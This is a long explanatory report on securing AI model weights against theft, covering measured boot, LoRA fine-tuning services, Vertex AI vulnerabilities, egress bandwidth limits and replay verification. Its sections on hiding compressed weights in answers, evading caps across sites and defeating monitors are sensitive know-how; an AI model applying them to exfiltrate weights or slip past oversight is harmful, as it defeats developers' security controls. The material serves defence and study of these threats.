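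Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent a program from reading or writing outside the memory set aside for it. Such mistakes cause many of the flaws in kernels, drivers and firmware, which are mostly written in C and C++. Rewriting a Linux-sized program would take many years, so it makes sense to start with small, exposed parts, such as the code that reads requests. Rust wouldn't have prevented the pickle mistake, the missing login check in AMI's controller or the published LiteLLM key. It also lets programmers switch off its checks where they need direct control of memory. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found a flaw in a hypervisor program written in a memory-safe language, and that the flaw let a virtual machine corrupt the host's memory.

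Manufacturers can digitally sign firmware so that the device rejects any version without a valid signature. This would make an implant like Cloudborne's much harder to install. Signing doesn't help if the genuine firmware is faulty, and an attacker may be able to reinstall an old signed version with a known flaw unless the device also blocks downgrades.

Signature checks can fail without anyone noticing. If one component in the starting sequence doesn't check the next, everything after it is suspect, and the operating system can't be relied on to report the problem because it may be part of it. The security developer Matthew Garrett, writing as mjg59 (2023) in *Roots of Trust are difficult*, concludes that such checks can't solve this alone and that the operator needs proof from the hardware at the bottom of the chain. Measured boot supplies it. Before each component *c* starts, the one before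 it computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the component changes. A security chip then combines the fingerprint with the value *r* that it already holds:

$$r_i = H\big(r_{i-1} \,\|\, H(c_i)\big).$$

Here *H* is the hash function and ∥ joins two values end to end. Software can add to the chip's record but can't erase it without restarting the machine. The chip signs the final value, and a separate verifier compares it with the expected one. A key management service can then withhold the model's key from a server whose record doesn't match.

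The verifier needs a list of acceptable components, and frequent patching makes this list hard to maintain. If ten layers are being updated and the fleet contains an old and a new version of each, one type of server has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible final values. In practice the server also sends a log of each component's fingerprint, so the verifier has to know only 20 versions and can check the log against the signed final value. The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* adds that the manufacturer must vouch for each device's identity before shipping it. That should also help against the counterfeit chips that Osborne reports in global distribution channels.

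Measured boot records what a machine started with, so it would miss the change in the Eclypsium demonstration, which happens after the weights are loaded. An operator could periodically recompute fingerprints of the weights, but if the compromised host computes them, it can report the expected values. Reliably detecting such a change would require a check outside the host's control, perhaps in the accelerator itself.

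Management controllers should have a separate network that only a few administrators can reach. This would have kept most outsiders from reaching the AMI flaw. Microsoft similarly advises never exposing gateways' management pages to the internet. But a separate network doesn't block the route from the host to the controller, which was all the Cloudborne attacker needed. An operator therefore also has to restrict which commands the host can send to the controller, and reinstall the controller's firmware whenever a machine changes hands.

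## How do fine-tuning and adapter services widen the exposure?

A machine that only serves a model can run the same reviewed program continuously. Many AI companies also offer fine-tuning, in which a customer trains the model further on its own examples. An insurer might use 5,000 past claims to teach a model to sort new ones the way its staff would. To offer this, the AI company has to load the weights of the original, or base, model onto machines that also process the customer's files and sometimes run the customer's code.

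### Full fine-tuning and low-rank adapters

Full fine-tuning can change every weight, so each customer ends up with a new model as large as the original. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is much cheaper. It leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of extra ones, the adapter. For a grid of weights *W* with *d* rows and *k* columns, the customised grid is

$$W' = W + BA,$$

where *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns. The number *r*, known as the rank, is small. As *Recover-LoRA* (2025) explains, *W* stays fixed during training and only *A* and *B* change.

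For a square grid with *n* rows, training adjusts 2*nr* numbers instead of *n*², according to *LoTR* (2024). With 10,000 rows and a rank of 16, the adapter has

$$2\times 10{,}000\times 16 = 320{,}000\ \text{numbers},$$

against 100 million in the grid itself, or 0.32%. At that ratio, an adapter for the trillion-weight model used as an example earlier would take up 3.2 GB at one byte per number, while the model takes up 1 TB. The inventors of LoRA adapted only the grids in the attention layers, so many adapters are smaller still.

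The operator can merge a finished adapter into the base by computing *W'* and saving the result. This produces an ordinary model of full size, and a thief would find it about as useful as the base. The operator can also keep the adapter in its own file and add its effect during inference:

$$Y = WX + \alpha BAX.$$

Here *X* is the layer's input and *Y* is its output. The scaling factor α sets how strongly the adapter affects the output, and in a merged model it is included in *B*.

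### One base model for many customers

When the adapters stay separate, the *WX* part of the calculation uses the same weights for every customer. The serving engine can batch requests from 64 customers, read *W* once for all of them, and then add each customer's small correction. The accelerator also has to read the 64 adapters from memory. At 0.32% each, they add about 20% to the weight data it reads per step.

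Customers with fully fine-tuned models can't share a replica in this way. If 1,000 customers each had a full version of the trillion-weight model, their weights would fill 1,000 TB, compared with 4.2 TB for one base and 1,000 adapters. Most of the replicas would also sit nearly idle. Sharing one base is cheaper and, like batching, leaves fewer copies of it to steal.

Hosted services mostly use adapters. Microsoft uses LoRA to fine-tune the models it hosts, according to its *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, and Google Cloud offers Gemini customers adapter sizes of 1, 2, 4 and 8. If these numbers are ranks, as seems likely, the largest adapter is half the size of the one in the example. Amazon offers both adapters and full fine-tuning for its own closed models, called Nova.

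### What a training job adds to serving

LoRA training doesn't change the base weights, but it has to read them. For each batch of examples, the training program runs the text forward through the model and measures the error, then works backward through the layers to calculate how each number in the adapter should change. Both passes use the base weights, so the whole base model has to be in the accelerators' memory as plaintext.

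AWS's *Amazon Nova customization on Amazon SageMaker HyperPod* lists the hardware needed for one kind of training on Nova 2 models: at least two machines with 16 GPUs in total for an adapter, and four machines with 32 GPUs in total for full fine-tuning. If 100 customers trained at once on separate machines, they would create 100 temporary copies of the base model. That is about 2% of the 4,600 flagship replicas estimated earlier, so the number of extra copies matters less than what happens on the machines that hold them.

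Unlike serving, fine-tuning connects to the customer's storage. AWS's *Model customization access and security* describes how a Bedrock training job downloads the customer's examples and writes its results back, using permissions that the customer can restrict to named storage areas. These restrictions protect the customer's other data. They protect the developer's model less, because the job can read the base weights and also write to storage that the customer controls. If a flaw in the training software let a crafted file run code, that code could copy the weights to the customer's storage. Legitimate results are mostly small files of measurements, so a low limit on how much data a job may write would remove most of the danger with little disruption to legitimate jobs.

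Some customers also supply code. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model answers a question, a program called a grader scores the answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. According to OpenAI's *Graders*, customers can write this program in Python. It receives the model's answer and the customer's reference data, and must return a single number. The code must be under 256 kB, can't use the network, and gets at most two minutes, 2 GB of memory and 1 GB of disk space. An outside user's account, *OpenAI now has an RL API which is broadly accessible*, also describes a sandbox cut off from the internet.

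These limits are sensible. The grader doesn't need the weights, so OpenAI can run it on a host that has never held them. A customer who broke out of the sandbox would then still have to break into another machine to reach the model. If the grader ran on the same machine as the training program to save time, the sandbox would be the only barrier between the customer's code and the weights.

Amazon and the AI company Thinking Machines leave the customer's code with the customer. AWS's *Amazon Nova Forge* (2025) describes graders that run in the customer's own environment. With Thinking Machines' training service, *Tinker*, the customer's whole training program runs on an ordinary computer and sends the service a few kinds of command, such as "process these examples" or "update the adapter". This keeps unknown code away from the weights, but the model's answers have to cross a network before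 the customer can score them.

Training also creates new files. Adapters are small, but full fine-tuning produces complete models, which the operator has to store. Microsoft has warned users of its global training option that it may copy the resulting weights to another region. Nova Forge widens the exposure further by letting customers start from early checkpoints of Nova, saved at several stages of its training. The service has to load these checkpoints onto machines that also process customers' data.

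### What customers may upload, run and download

| Service | What the customer uploads | Where the customer's code runs | Can the customer download the tuned model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI fine-tuning | Examples and graders | OpenAI's sandbox | No |
| Microsoft Foundry | Examples and a grader | Microsoft's service | No, for serverless tuning |
| Amazon Nova | Examples | The customer's own environment | No; AWS keeps the files |
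| Gemini on Vertex AI | Examples, in a file of up to 1 GB | The tuning job takes none | No |
| Tinker | Examples, sent in batches | The customer's own computer | Yes |

Tinker can allow downloads without exposing a private base model because it works only with open-weight models, which anyone can already get. These models range from 1 billion to over a trillion weights. The entry for Microsoft is based on the company's 2024 document *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog*.

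Providers seldom offer fine-tuning for their most capable closed models. In June 2026, Microsoft listed reinforcement fine-tuning for the small o4-mini, and for GPT-5 by invitation only. As of April, Google hadn't offered tuning for any Gemini 3 model, according to a customer's forum post, *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*, though it may have since.

OpenAI is ending its fine-tuning service, at least in self-service form. OpenAI's *Deprecations* shows that it stopped accepting new organisations on 7 May 2026 and will stop creating tuned models for existing customers on 6 January 2027. Models that customers have already tuned will run until OpenAI retires their base models, which can keep old weights in service for a long time. OpenAI scheduled the shutdown of its tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 models for October 2026. Such old weights are of little value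 to a thief, so fine-tuning at OpenAI probably adds little to the exposure of the models that matter most. Amazon, by contrast, is adding more ways to tune Nova and giving customers deeper access to its training stages.

### The flaws in Vertex AI

The best-documented security failures in a tuning service are two flaws in Vertex AI, Google's platform for training and running models. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found the flaws and published them in November 2024 (The Hacker News, 2024).

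According to Unit 42's *ModeLeak*, the first flaw gave training jobs that run a customer's own code far more permissions than they needed. The researchers' training job could read all the storage and database tables in its project, the unit in which a Google customer groups its resources. The second flaw let a malicious model, once deployed, read the other models deployed in the same project. A company could have triggered this by downloading a tampered model from a public site and deploying it.

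Unit 42 tested the flaws in its own project, where it copied the adapter files of tuned language models and complete copies of ordinary, smaller machine-learning models. The report's summary refers to stealing large language models (LLMs), but its evidence includes no base weights of any language model. Although Google had disabled the export button for tuned language models, the malicious model's account could read the storage that held the adapter files. Google fixed both flaws.

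In June 2026, *Pickle in the Middle* (Hadad, 2026), from Unit 42, described a more serious case, a flaw in the software customers use to upload models to Vertex AI. The software didn't check who owned the storage area it was uploading to. Under certain conditions, an outsider with no access to the victim's project could replace the victim's model with a malicious one during the upload. The model file was in pickle, the Python format behind the serving-engine flaws described earlier, so the outsider's code ran as soon as the server loaded the file. In the test, that code gained access to other deployments' files, including a complete model with its trained weights. Here too, Hadad mentions no base weights of a language model. The researchers reported the flaw on 5 March, and Google released fixes on 31 March and 15 April.

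The 2024 attack required someone inside the project to deploy a malicious model from elsewhere, but in the 2026 attack the victim only had to upload and deploy its own model in the usual way. In both, the malicious code ran under a service account with the same name, and that account could read models belonging to other deployments. Apparently, Google's 2024 fixes left some of this access in place, or it came back later. Palo Alto Networks sells products that protect against such attacks, but Google accepted the company's findings and gave the later one its top severity rating.

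Both cases exposed customers' tuned models. Google evidently kept its base language models somewhere that neither test reached, which was possible because the adapters were separate files. If the adapters had been merged into the base language models, the researchers would have obtained the base models too.

### What an adapter reveals about the base

A thief who has only an adapter can't run the model. The adapter's correction *BAX* is meant to be added to *WX*, which can't be computed without the base weights *W*.

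The adapter file does reveal some facts about the base model. The dimensions of *A* and *B* match those of the weight matrices they modify, so they show the model's width, and the number of such pairs indicates how many layers it has. Carlini and colleagues needed hundreds of dollars' worth of queries to learn the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo. These facts are useful to a competitor, but they don't disclose the base model's weights.

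The numbers inside the adapter say more about the customer's data than about *W*. In the simplest form of training, each step changes *A* by an amount proportional to

$$B^{\top} G X^{\top},$$

where *G* measures how the error depends on the layer's output. Each row of this change is a weighted sum of the values in *X*, the numbers that the customer's examples produced inside the model. *W* influences *X* and *G* only indirectly. There are also 300 times as many unknown numbers in *W* as there are numbers in the adapter. No published method appears to recover a base model from an adapter alone.

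Merged models are different. *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (2024) considers an attacker who holds the full weights of several models, each made by merging a different adapter into the same secret base. Each tuned grid is then *W* plus a product of low rank:

$$W'_i = W + B_iA_i.$$

The attacker looks for a single base weight matrix *W* that differs from each tuned matrix by a matrix of rank *r* or less. One tuned model leaves countless candidates, but each further model rules some out. *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights* (2024) describes this as recovering the base from "multiple LoRAs", meaning several models with their adapters merged in, not the adapters alone. The attack adds little for someone who steals a closed model, because even one merged copy is already usable. It would mainly help a thief who wanted to remove something the tuning had added,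 such as a habit of refusing dangerous requests.

A stolen adapter can still be a serious loss for the customer. *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights* shows that the adapters of image-generating models reveal how many images the customer trained on. A thief who can also run the base model may learn much more, because tuned models can repeat parts of their training data, as AWS's *Encryption of custom models* warns. If the base model is open, any thief can run it.

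### Defences

The most valuable precaution for a developer is never to let a customer download a merged or fully fine-tuned model, because that would hand over the base model. Amazon does this with restricted model packages. AWS's *Restricted Model Packages* explains that the customer gets a reference to the tuned model and can use it within approved Amazon services, but can't view, export or download the files. AWS currently applies these restrictions to models from one kind of reinforcement training.

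AWS planned an extension for the third quarter of 2026 that would let a customer feed such a package into another training job. The customer's training code would then receive the model's files as if it had loaded them from ordinary storage, so the ban on downloads would be only as strong as that job's isolation. A ban also offers little protection if the customer administers the machine. Microsoft's managed compute service puts a model's weights on dedicated virtual machines that the customer administers, so it suits open models much better than secret ones.

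Isolating training jobs makes them less convenient for customers. According to AWS's *Limitations of customizing Amazon Nova models*, customers who tune Nova on Amazon's SageMaker platform can't log in to the training machine to see why a job is slow, or keep a machine running between jobs to save start-up time. AWS gives "security controls" as the reason for both restrictions. Both make sense, because a login would give the customer a way to look for the base weights, and a machine kept running between jobs might still have them in memory.

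*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft, would put fine-tuning inside the same isolated areas as other work that reads the weights, and would allow only tested and signed code there. A grader that a customer had just written would probably not qualify, so it would have to run outside those areas.

Safe file formats would have stopped the last step of the 2026 attack. Training examples usually arrive as plain text, which a program can read without executing anything. Models and adapters should come in a format such as safetensors, which holds only arrays of numbers and their labels. Someone could still swap one model for another, but the swapped file could only change the model's answers, not take over the server, unless the program that reads it has an exploitable flaw.

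Many services also encrypt each customer's tuned model with a separate key, so a stolen key opens only one customer's model. On Bedrock, customers can manage this key and withdraw Amazon's access to it at any time. For Nova on SageMaker, AWS used its own keys in late 2025 and didn't support customers' keys, according to AWS's *Amazon Nova customization on SageMaker training jobs*.

Fine-tuning and adapter services protect the developer only if the base model and the adapters are kept separate. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that an organisation that adapts a model may count as its owner, so a tuned model can have two owners with different secrets. If the adapter is a separate file, each owner can encrypt its own file. If an operator stores 1,000 merged models under 1,000 keys, each key decrypts a full copy of the base model.

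## How long would it take to copy the weights out, and can rate limits prevent it?

Over an unrestricted 10-gigabit connection, an intruder could copy a terabyte of weights out of a data centre in about 13 minutes. But a machine that serves a model normally sends out very little data. The replica used in the fleet estimate holds a trillion weights in 1 TB and handles 50,000 tokens a second. If it reads 70 prompt tokens for every token it writes, as in the commercial traces described earlier, it sends out about 240 MB of text a day. At that rate, it would take more than 11 years to send out 1 TB.

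A developer can take advantage of this difference by setting an egress limit, a cap on how much data may leave the protected machines in a given time. If the cap is close to the rate required to send customers their answers, a thief can't copy the weights quickly, and copying them slowly gives the developer time to notice. The copying time depends mainly on how far the thief can compress the weights and how much of the permitted traffic the thief can use.

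### Estimating the time

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, put these factors into a formula. They assume that the attacker already controls the inference server but can't carry anything out by hand. The defender checks that all outgoing traffic has the format of normal answers, so the attacker has to hide the weights inside answers sent to fake customer accounts. The time in days is

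$$T=\frac{M\times c}{E\times N\times s}.$$

Here *M* is the size of the model in bits and *c* is the fraction of that size left after compression. *E* is the number of bits the service sends each user per day, *N* is the number of accounts the attacker controls, and *s* is the share of each answer that can carry hidden data.

Their example is a model with 1.8 trillion weights at 16 bits each, or 2.88 × 10¹³ bits. Compression to 1/32 leaves 112.5 GB. The attacker controls 200,000 accounts, 0.2% of an assumed 100 million daily users. A tenth of each answer can carry hidden data, because published methods can hide up to 5 bits in an average word, which takes up 40. If each account receives ten pages of text a day, or 240,000 bits, the theft takes

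$$T=\frac{2.88\times10^{13}\times\frac{1}{32}}{240{,}000\times200{,}000\times0.1}\approx 188\ \text{days}.$$

If each account also receives an image, half an hour of speech and half an hour of video, *E* rises to 9.24 billion bits and *T* falls to 0.0049 days, about seven minutes.

| What each account receives per day | Time without compression | Time with compression to 1/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 16 years | 188 days |
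| Text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, one image and 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

The attacker also has to avoid detection for the whole period. If the defender has a fixed chance *p* of noticing on any one day, a theft lasting *T* days succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*. Brown and colleagues set *p* at 0.1%, which gives the 188-day theft an 83% chance of success and the 16-year one a 0.25% chance. With a *p* of 1%, the 188-day theft would succeed only 15% of the time, so better detection can help as much as a lower limit. The model doesn't include the likelihood that a busier attacker is easier to notice, which is a good reason not to take the seven-minute figure literally.

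Anthropic's February 2026 complaint about distillation involved about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. With that many, the text-only theft would take more than four years if each account behaved like an average user, but a thief's accounts don't have to. The thief needs about 1.1 TB of answers in total, or 280 billion tokens. The exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba, at the 600 GB estimated earlier, would supply more than half of that in three months. A determined customer can apparently obtain text on roughly the necessary scale, although Anthropic did notice those exchanges.

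### How far a thief can compress the weights

Operators already compress weights to save memory, often to 8 or 4 bits each, but they need a version that runs fast. A thief can accept a damaged copy and spend weeks repairing it elsewhere. Brown and colleagues tested how much more compression this allows. Their method sorts small groups of weights into clusters and stores only which cluster each group belongs to, plus a few corrections. They then unpacked the weights and trained the model further on ordinary text to restore its abilities.

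They measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores about 25%, and compared their method with AQLM, a leading way to compress models for normal use. The uncompressed models store 16 bits per weight.

| Model | Bits per weight | Accuracy after compression and repair | Accuracy with AQLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B (56.5% uncompressed) | 2.03 | 55.5% | 50.7% |
| | 1.15 | 54.9% | 23.5% |
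| | 0.58 | 48.4% | 24.1% |
| Qwen2-7B (70.5% uncompressed) | 3.01 | 65.5% | 65.6% |
| | 2.26 | 61.2% | 60.3% |
| | 1.52 | 48.5% | 34.0% |

At 1.15 bits per weight, the smaller model lost only 1.6 percentage points. Brown and colleagues call this 16-fold compression, though 16 divided by 1.15 is about 14. Some of the damage doesn't show up in this test. On ordinary web text, the model's average prediction error rose from 3.28 to 3.69, so it typically gave the correct next token about a third less probability than before.

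Qwen2-7B did much worse, losing 9 points at 2.26 bits and 22 at 1.52. It had only 50 million tokens of repair training, compared with a billion for the smaller model, so the two results aren't directly comparable. A thief able to steal a flagship model could presumably do more repair training. Still, the 1/32 in the worked example means half a bit per weight, which is lower than anything in the table.

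The most alarming figure is an extrapolation by Brown and colleagues, who suggest that Llama 3 70B might compress 160-fold, to 0.1 bits per weight. That would fit its 70 billion weights into less than 1 GB. They base this on how closely the unpacked weights matched the originals, and didn't fully test whether the model still worked. If a flagship model compressed that well, the 188 days would fall to 38. The evidence for large models is too limited to rely on the 160-fold figure, but a security team would be unwise to assume that its model can't shrink at least tenfold.

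### Altering the weights as a defence

Brown and colleagues also tried making weights harder to compress. The compression method relies on patterns in the numbers, so they trained a small model with a penalty on correlations between the rows of its weight matrices. This made compression only 3 to 10% harder. In the worked example, the change would delay the thief by at most 19 days.

Another defence changes the weights at regular intervals without changing the answers. Two grids in an attention layer, *W*_Q and *W*_K, affect the result only through their product, so an operator can transform both with any invertible matrix *O*:

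$$(O^{-\top}W_Q)^{\top}(OW_K)=W_Q^{\top}W_K.$$

Changing the model partway through a theft leaves the thief with pieces that don't fit together, but standard linear algebra can convert them to a common form. When Brown and colleagues did this for one layer and put the result into a smaller model, it took only tens of training steps to make it useful. Recovering a whole model this way was much harder, so the defence may still make theft harder.

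They favour a forensic watermark as a defence, a hidden mark in the weights that shows where a stolen copy came from. In a test, they spread a 128-bit message recording the time and the server across randomly chosen weights in one layer of a small model. Computing the watermark took 0.1 seconds on an A100 GPU. They could still read the whole message after training the model on another 1.2 million tokens, but they didn't test it against someone trying to remove it. Heavy compression might also destroy the mark, along with other fine detail.

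A watermark can help a developer find the leaking site and could support a lawsuit, but it doesn't stop the theft. The developer has to obtain the stolen weights to read the watermark, and would probably never obtain them from an intelligence agency that ran its copy in secret.

### Where the limit sits

Ryan Greenblatt set out a detailed plan for an egress limit in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, published in 2024 by the AI-safety research group Redwood Research. The plan divides the service into an inner data centre, which holds the weights, and an outer one, which communicates with customers. It limits how much data can travel from the inner centre to the outer one. Prompts don't count towards the limit because they travel inward and don't have to be sent back. Reasoning hidden from the customer and drafts the model rejects don't have to count either, because they can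 stay in the inner centre.

The prefill and decode machines both have to be inside the rate-limited boundary. The key-value caches that pass between them are far larger than the answers, so a cap low enough to protect the weights would block the caches.

Redwood Research also proposes compressing the answers. Both centres run a weak model that the developer could afford to lose, trained to imitate the strong one. If the weak model gives the next token a probability *q*, then the inner centre needs only about

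$$-\log_2 q\ \text{bits}$$

to tell the outer centre which token the strong model chose. A token with a probability of 97% takes 0.04 bits and one with a probability of 1% takes 6.6. In a small experiment by Fabien Roger, this kind of compression got answers below 1 bit per token, compared with about 32 bits for plain text. The experiment used small models that always chose the likeliest token, which is the easy case. Reaching 0.1 bits would probably require training the strong model to write more predictably.

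The table gives the time needed to send out one copy of the trillion-weight model from a site with 100 of the replicas described at the beginning of this section. It assumes that all the replicas are working at full capacity and that the cap exactly matches the site's output of answers.

| Size of each output token | Cap per day | Full copy, 1 TB | Copy at half a bit per weight, 62.5 GB | The 62.5 GB copy, using a tenth of the cap |
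|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 bits (plain text) | 24 GB | 41 days | 2.6 days | 26 days |
| 1 bit | 0.76 GB | 3.6 years | 82 days | 2.3 years |
| 0.1 bits | 0.076 GB | 36 years | 2.3 years | 23 years |

Without answer compression, the cap protects fairly well against copying the full weights but badly against copying a compressed version. At 1 bit per token, copying would probably take longer than the model's commercial life, provided the thief can use only a small share of the traffic. Redwood Research argues that this share would be small because generating huge amounts of fake traffic for months is hard to hide, and real customers would notice if hidden data made their answers worse. Checking the outputs for hidden data could reduce the share further.

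Administrators' remote connections and the security team's logs and measurements must also cross the line. These flows can be small, but each needs its own cap, because an unlimited management connection would make the limit on answers pointless. The limit also has to work when the servers behind it are compromised. Redwood Research suggests splitting the optical signal between several independent monitors, preferably with chips from different manufacturers, and using cables that physically can't carry data faster than a certain rate. The monitors should also account for messages encoded in the timing of packets.

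Greenblatt estimated a 25% chance that such a scheme could cheaply force thieves to defeat the building's physical security, and a 60% chance that it would be useful without giving a strong guarantee. Even a perfect cap wouldn't stop an intruder who controls the servers from running the model there until the developer notices.

### Anthropic's bandwidth controls

Anthropic announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" in May 2025, alongside Claude Opus 4. They were among more than 100 measures in its new ASL-3 security standard, which is meant for models that might help people make weapons of mass destruction. The controls limit the rate of outgoing traffic from the environments that hold weights, and security systems can block a transfer that uses an unusual amount of bandwidth. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time until an attacker would find it very difficult to steal the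 weights before being detected, even after a serious break-in.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) calls this an experimental control and a step towards isolated networks, which may eventually be necessary. Setting the limits helped even before they were low, because staff had to find out what data was leaving and why. The document also lists "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" to Anthropic's security controls as continuing work. It doesn't say how many concern bandwidth, but a single permitted route for large files could undo the protection.

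In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that the controls make large-scale theft of "multi-terabyte" weights slower and easier to detect, and it used the same wording for Mythos Preview in April. Neither description gives the actual limits, so the table above can't include them. Both reports say that ASL-3 is not meant to stop sophisticated insiders or state attackers with new methods.

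The controls were still on Anthropic's list of ten notable measures in August, according to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had redacted caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six. The commentary adds that Anthropic expects the weights to become a more attractive target as it closes other routes. For instance, copying the weights becomes more appealing if distillation gets harder.

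Anthropic's view of isolated networks changed during 2026. *Previous goals* describes a plan to simulate them on a small scale, with a few restricted lines for remote access. In May, the company doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By 19 October, it had built prototypes, run workloads in them to measure how much they reduced productivity, and planned to deploy inference in isolated environments "in the near future". It had put less effort into physical security to match. Isolated inference systems still have to send answers to customers, so they will need some kind of egress limit.

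### Agents, images and video

The case for egress limits depends on the model's weights being large compared with its total output. In 2024 Redwood Research guessed that GPT-6 would take up 100 TB. A short book for every person on Earth would take up only 10 TB, if compressed to an optimistic 0.1 bits per token. Anthropic's phrase "multi-terabyte" suggests that flagship models are smaller than Redwood guessed, and for a 3 TB model the same output would be more than three times the size of the weights.

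Present usage looks a little better for the defender. If a flagship model handles 10 trillion tokens a day and one in 71 is output, it produces about 26 trillion output tokens in six months. At 1 bit per token, that is 3.2 TB, enough for three full copies of a trillion-weight model, or 51 copies compressed to half a bit per weight. Redwood Research expected a thief's compression to change the result only by "some constant factor", but that factor may decide whether the scheme works.

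Agents could quickly increase the output. An agent that writes software all day might produce a million tokens, or 4 MB of text, about 130 times as much as the ten pages assumed for an ordinary user. If all 200,000 accounts in the worked example received that much, copying the weights would take a day and a half instead of 188 days. Most of this output is read by software, so customers are also less likely to notice odd wording. One remedy is to run the agent's tools inside the protected area so that only the finished work has to leave, but the agent's code then runs closer to the weights.

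Images and video are easier to deal with than the seven-minute example suggests, because that example lets the machine holding the language model's weights use the video service's full bandwidth. Brown and colleagues point out that a developer can run the video model on a separate group of machines and limit the data passing between the two. The language model sends a short description to the second group, which produces the video. The second group needs a high limit on outgoing data, but a thief who took it over would get only the video model's weights. A single model that produces both text and video would be harder to protect this way.

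### Many sites and new replicas

A thief who controls several sites can take a different part of the model from each. Suppose that six sites each have the 0.76 GB daily cap from the table. A compressed copy would take 82 days to leave through one site and 14 days through all six. To bring this back to 82 days, the developer would have to divide each site's usable allowance by six, which it can't do if customers need the capacity. It can add up the traffic from all sites and look for accounts that receive unusually large or small totals, but this requires the cloud companies to share reliable measurements.

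The limits may also differ between sites, and tight limits at most sites won't stop a thief who breaks into one that has none. Anthropic requires outside partners to have equivalent security controls. Its examples include audit logs, separation of systems and approval of access but not egress limits, though the list isn't exhaustive. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* warns that new computing capacity comes from providers of uneven security maturity.

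Starting a new replica is the most awkward exception, because the operator has to move a complete copy of the weights. The limit applies only to data leaving a protected area, so it doesn't affect copies made within the area or weights brought in from outside storage. But if replicas at a new site fetch the model from an existing site, the existing site must send out a terabyte, which would take 3.6 years at 0.76 GB a day.

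Exempting encrypted weights files from the limit would let a thief encrypt the weights under a different key and send them by the same route, because the monitor can't inspect what an encrypted file contains. Distributing every new version from one separate store is safer, because the serving sites then never need permission to send large files. Anthropic also uses cloud rules that prevent anyone from writing weights to storage outside its security perimeter, which would stop a careless copy to the wrong place. For the most sensitive models, Redwood Research suggests carrying the weights to the inference site on physical media and guarding them on the way.

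Frequent new versions help the defender a little. If a developer substantially retrains its model every few months, a thief who needs two years to copy the weights will collect pieces of several different models. But after a minor update, most weights will have barely changed, so the old pieces may still be usable.

### Carrying the weights out

*Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* observes that weights can leave a data centre over its internet connection or on a hard drive carried out the front door. A network limit has no effect on the second route, so the 188-day estimate assumes that nobody carries the weights out physically. The 112.5 GB copy would fit on an ordinary USB stick, and a technician could leave the building with it within minutes of making it.

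Redwood Research therefore pairs its limit with a building that has thick walls and a single entrance. Guards would search everyone who leaves, and staff would work in groups of five and watch each other. Maintenance makes this difficult, because technicians have to replace broken parts, and a failed storage drive can still hold data. An operator can destroy old drives on site and block the servers' USB ports. In a rented data centre, the cloud company's staff would have to carry out these precautions, even though they are among the people the precautions are meant to stop.

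## Can checking the outputs expose a server that leaks weights?

A cap on outgoing data slows a thief down, but it can't distinguish a genuine answer from one in which a compromised server has hidden part of the weights. A second, trusted machine can check for hidden data by running a random sample of customers' requests through the same model with the same random numbers, then comparing the results with the answers the server sent. Rinberg and colleagues proposed this defence in the November 2025 paper that described the attacker with 10,000 servers mentioned earlier.

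### How a replay works

A language model usually picks each token partly at random. The random numbers come from a formula that starts from a number called the seed, so anyone with the seed can reproduce them. Many serving engines add a random number to each token's score and choose the highest total:

$$\hat t=\arg\max_i\,(\ell_i+T g_i).$$

Here *ℓ*ᵢ is the model's score for token *i*, *g*ᵢ is the random number, and *T* is the temperature, a setting for how much randomness to allow. The trusted machine, or verifier, can compute every *g*ᵢ from the seed. If its scores match the server's, it must get the same tokens.

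Replaying an answer takes less computation than generating it because the verifier already has the finished text. It can process the prompt and answer together, as in prefill, and get the scores for every position in one pass instead of one pass per token. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) puts prefill throughput at three to five times that of ordinary generation.

The verifier also needs only a small sample. If 1% of answers carry hidden data, the chance that *n* randomly chosen answers include none of them is 0.99ⁿ, which falls to 1% at about 460 answers. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that one verifying GPU is enough for about 200,000 serving GPUs. The fleet of 148,000 accelerators estimated earlier would need less than one verifying GPU by that ratio, but a verifier has to hold the whole model, so the minimum is one replica of each model it checks, and probably one for each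 type of chip.

### Why honest replays differ

Accelerators round after almost every addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, give an example with 16-bit numbers:

$$(65504-65504)+1=1,\qquad 65504+(-65504+1)=0.$$

The second sum comes out as 0 because the format can't represent −65,503 and rounds it back to −65,504. The order of additions depends on the chip, the software version and the number of requests in the batch. In some mixture-of-experts models, other customers' tokens can also affect which experts process a given token.

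Most of these errors are too small to change the chosen token, but one changed token can change the rest of the answer. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test by Thinking Machines in which the same prompt, run 1,000 times with no randomness in the choice of tokens, produced 80 different answers. The verifier uses the server's own text as the context at each position, so an early difference doesn't carry over to later tokens. In Karvonen and colleagues' experiments, more than 98% of tokens then matched exactly.

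For the rest, their method, Token-DiFR, measures how far the server's token *t*\* was from winning:

$$\delta=(\ell_{\hat t}+T g_{\hat t})-(\ell_{t^*}+T g_{t^*}).$$

Suppose the verifier's totals are 9.31 for "big" and 9.30 for "large". If the server sent "large", rounding could easily explain the gap of 0.01. But if it sent a word with a total of 4, the gap would be 5.31, which rounding is very unlikely to explain.

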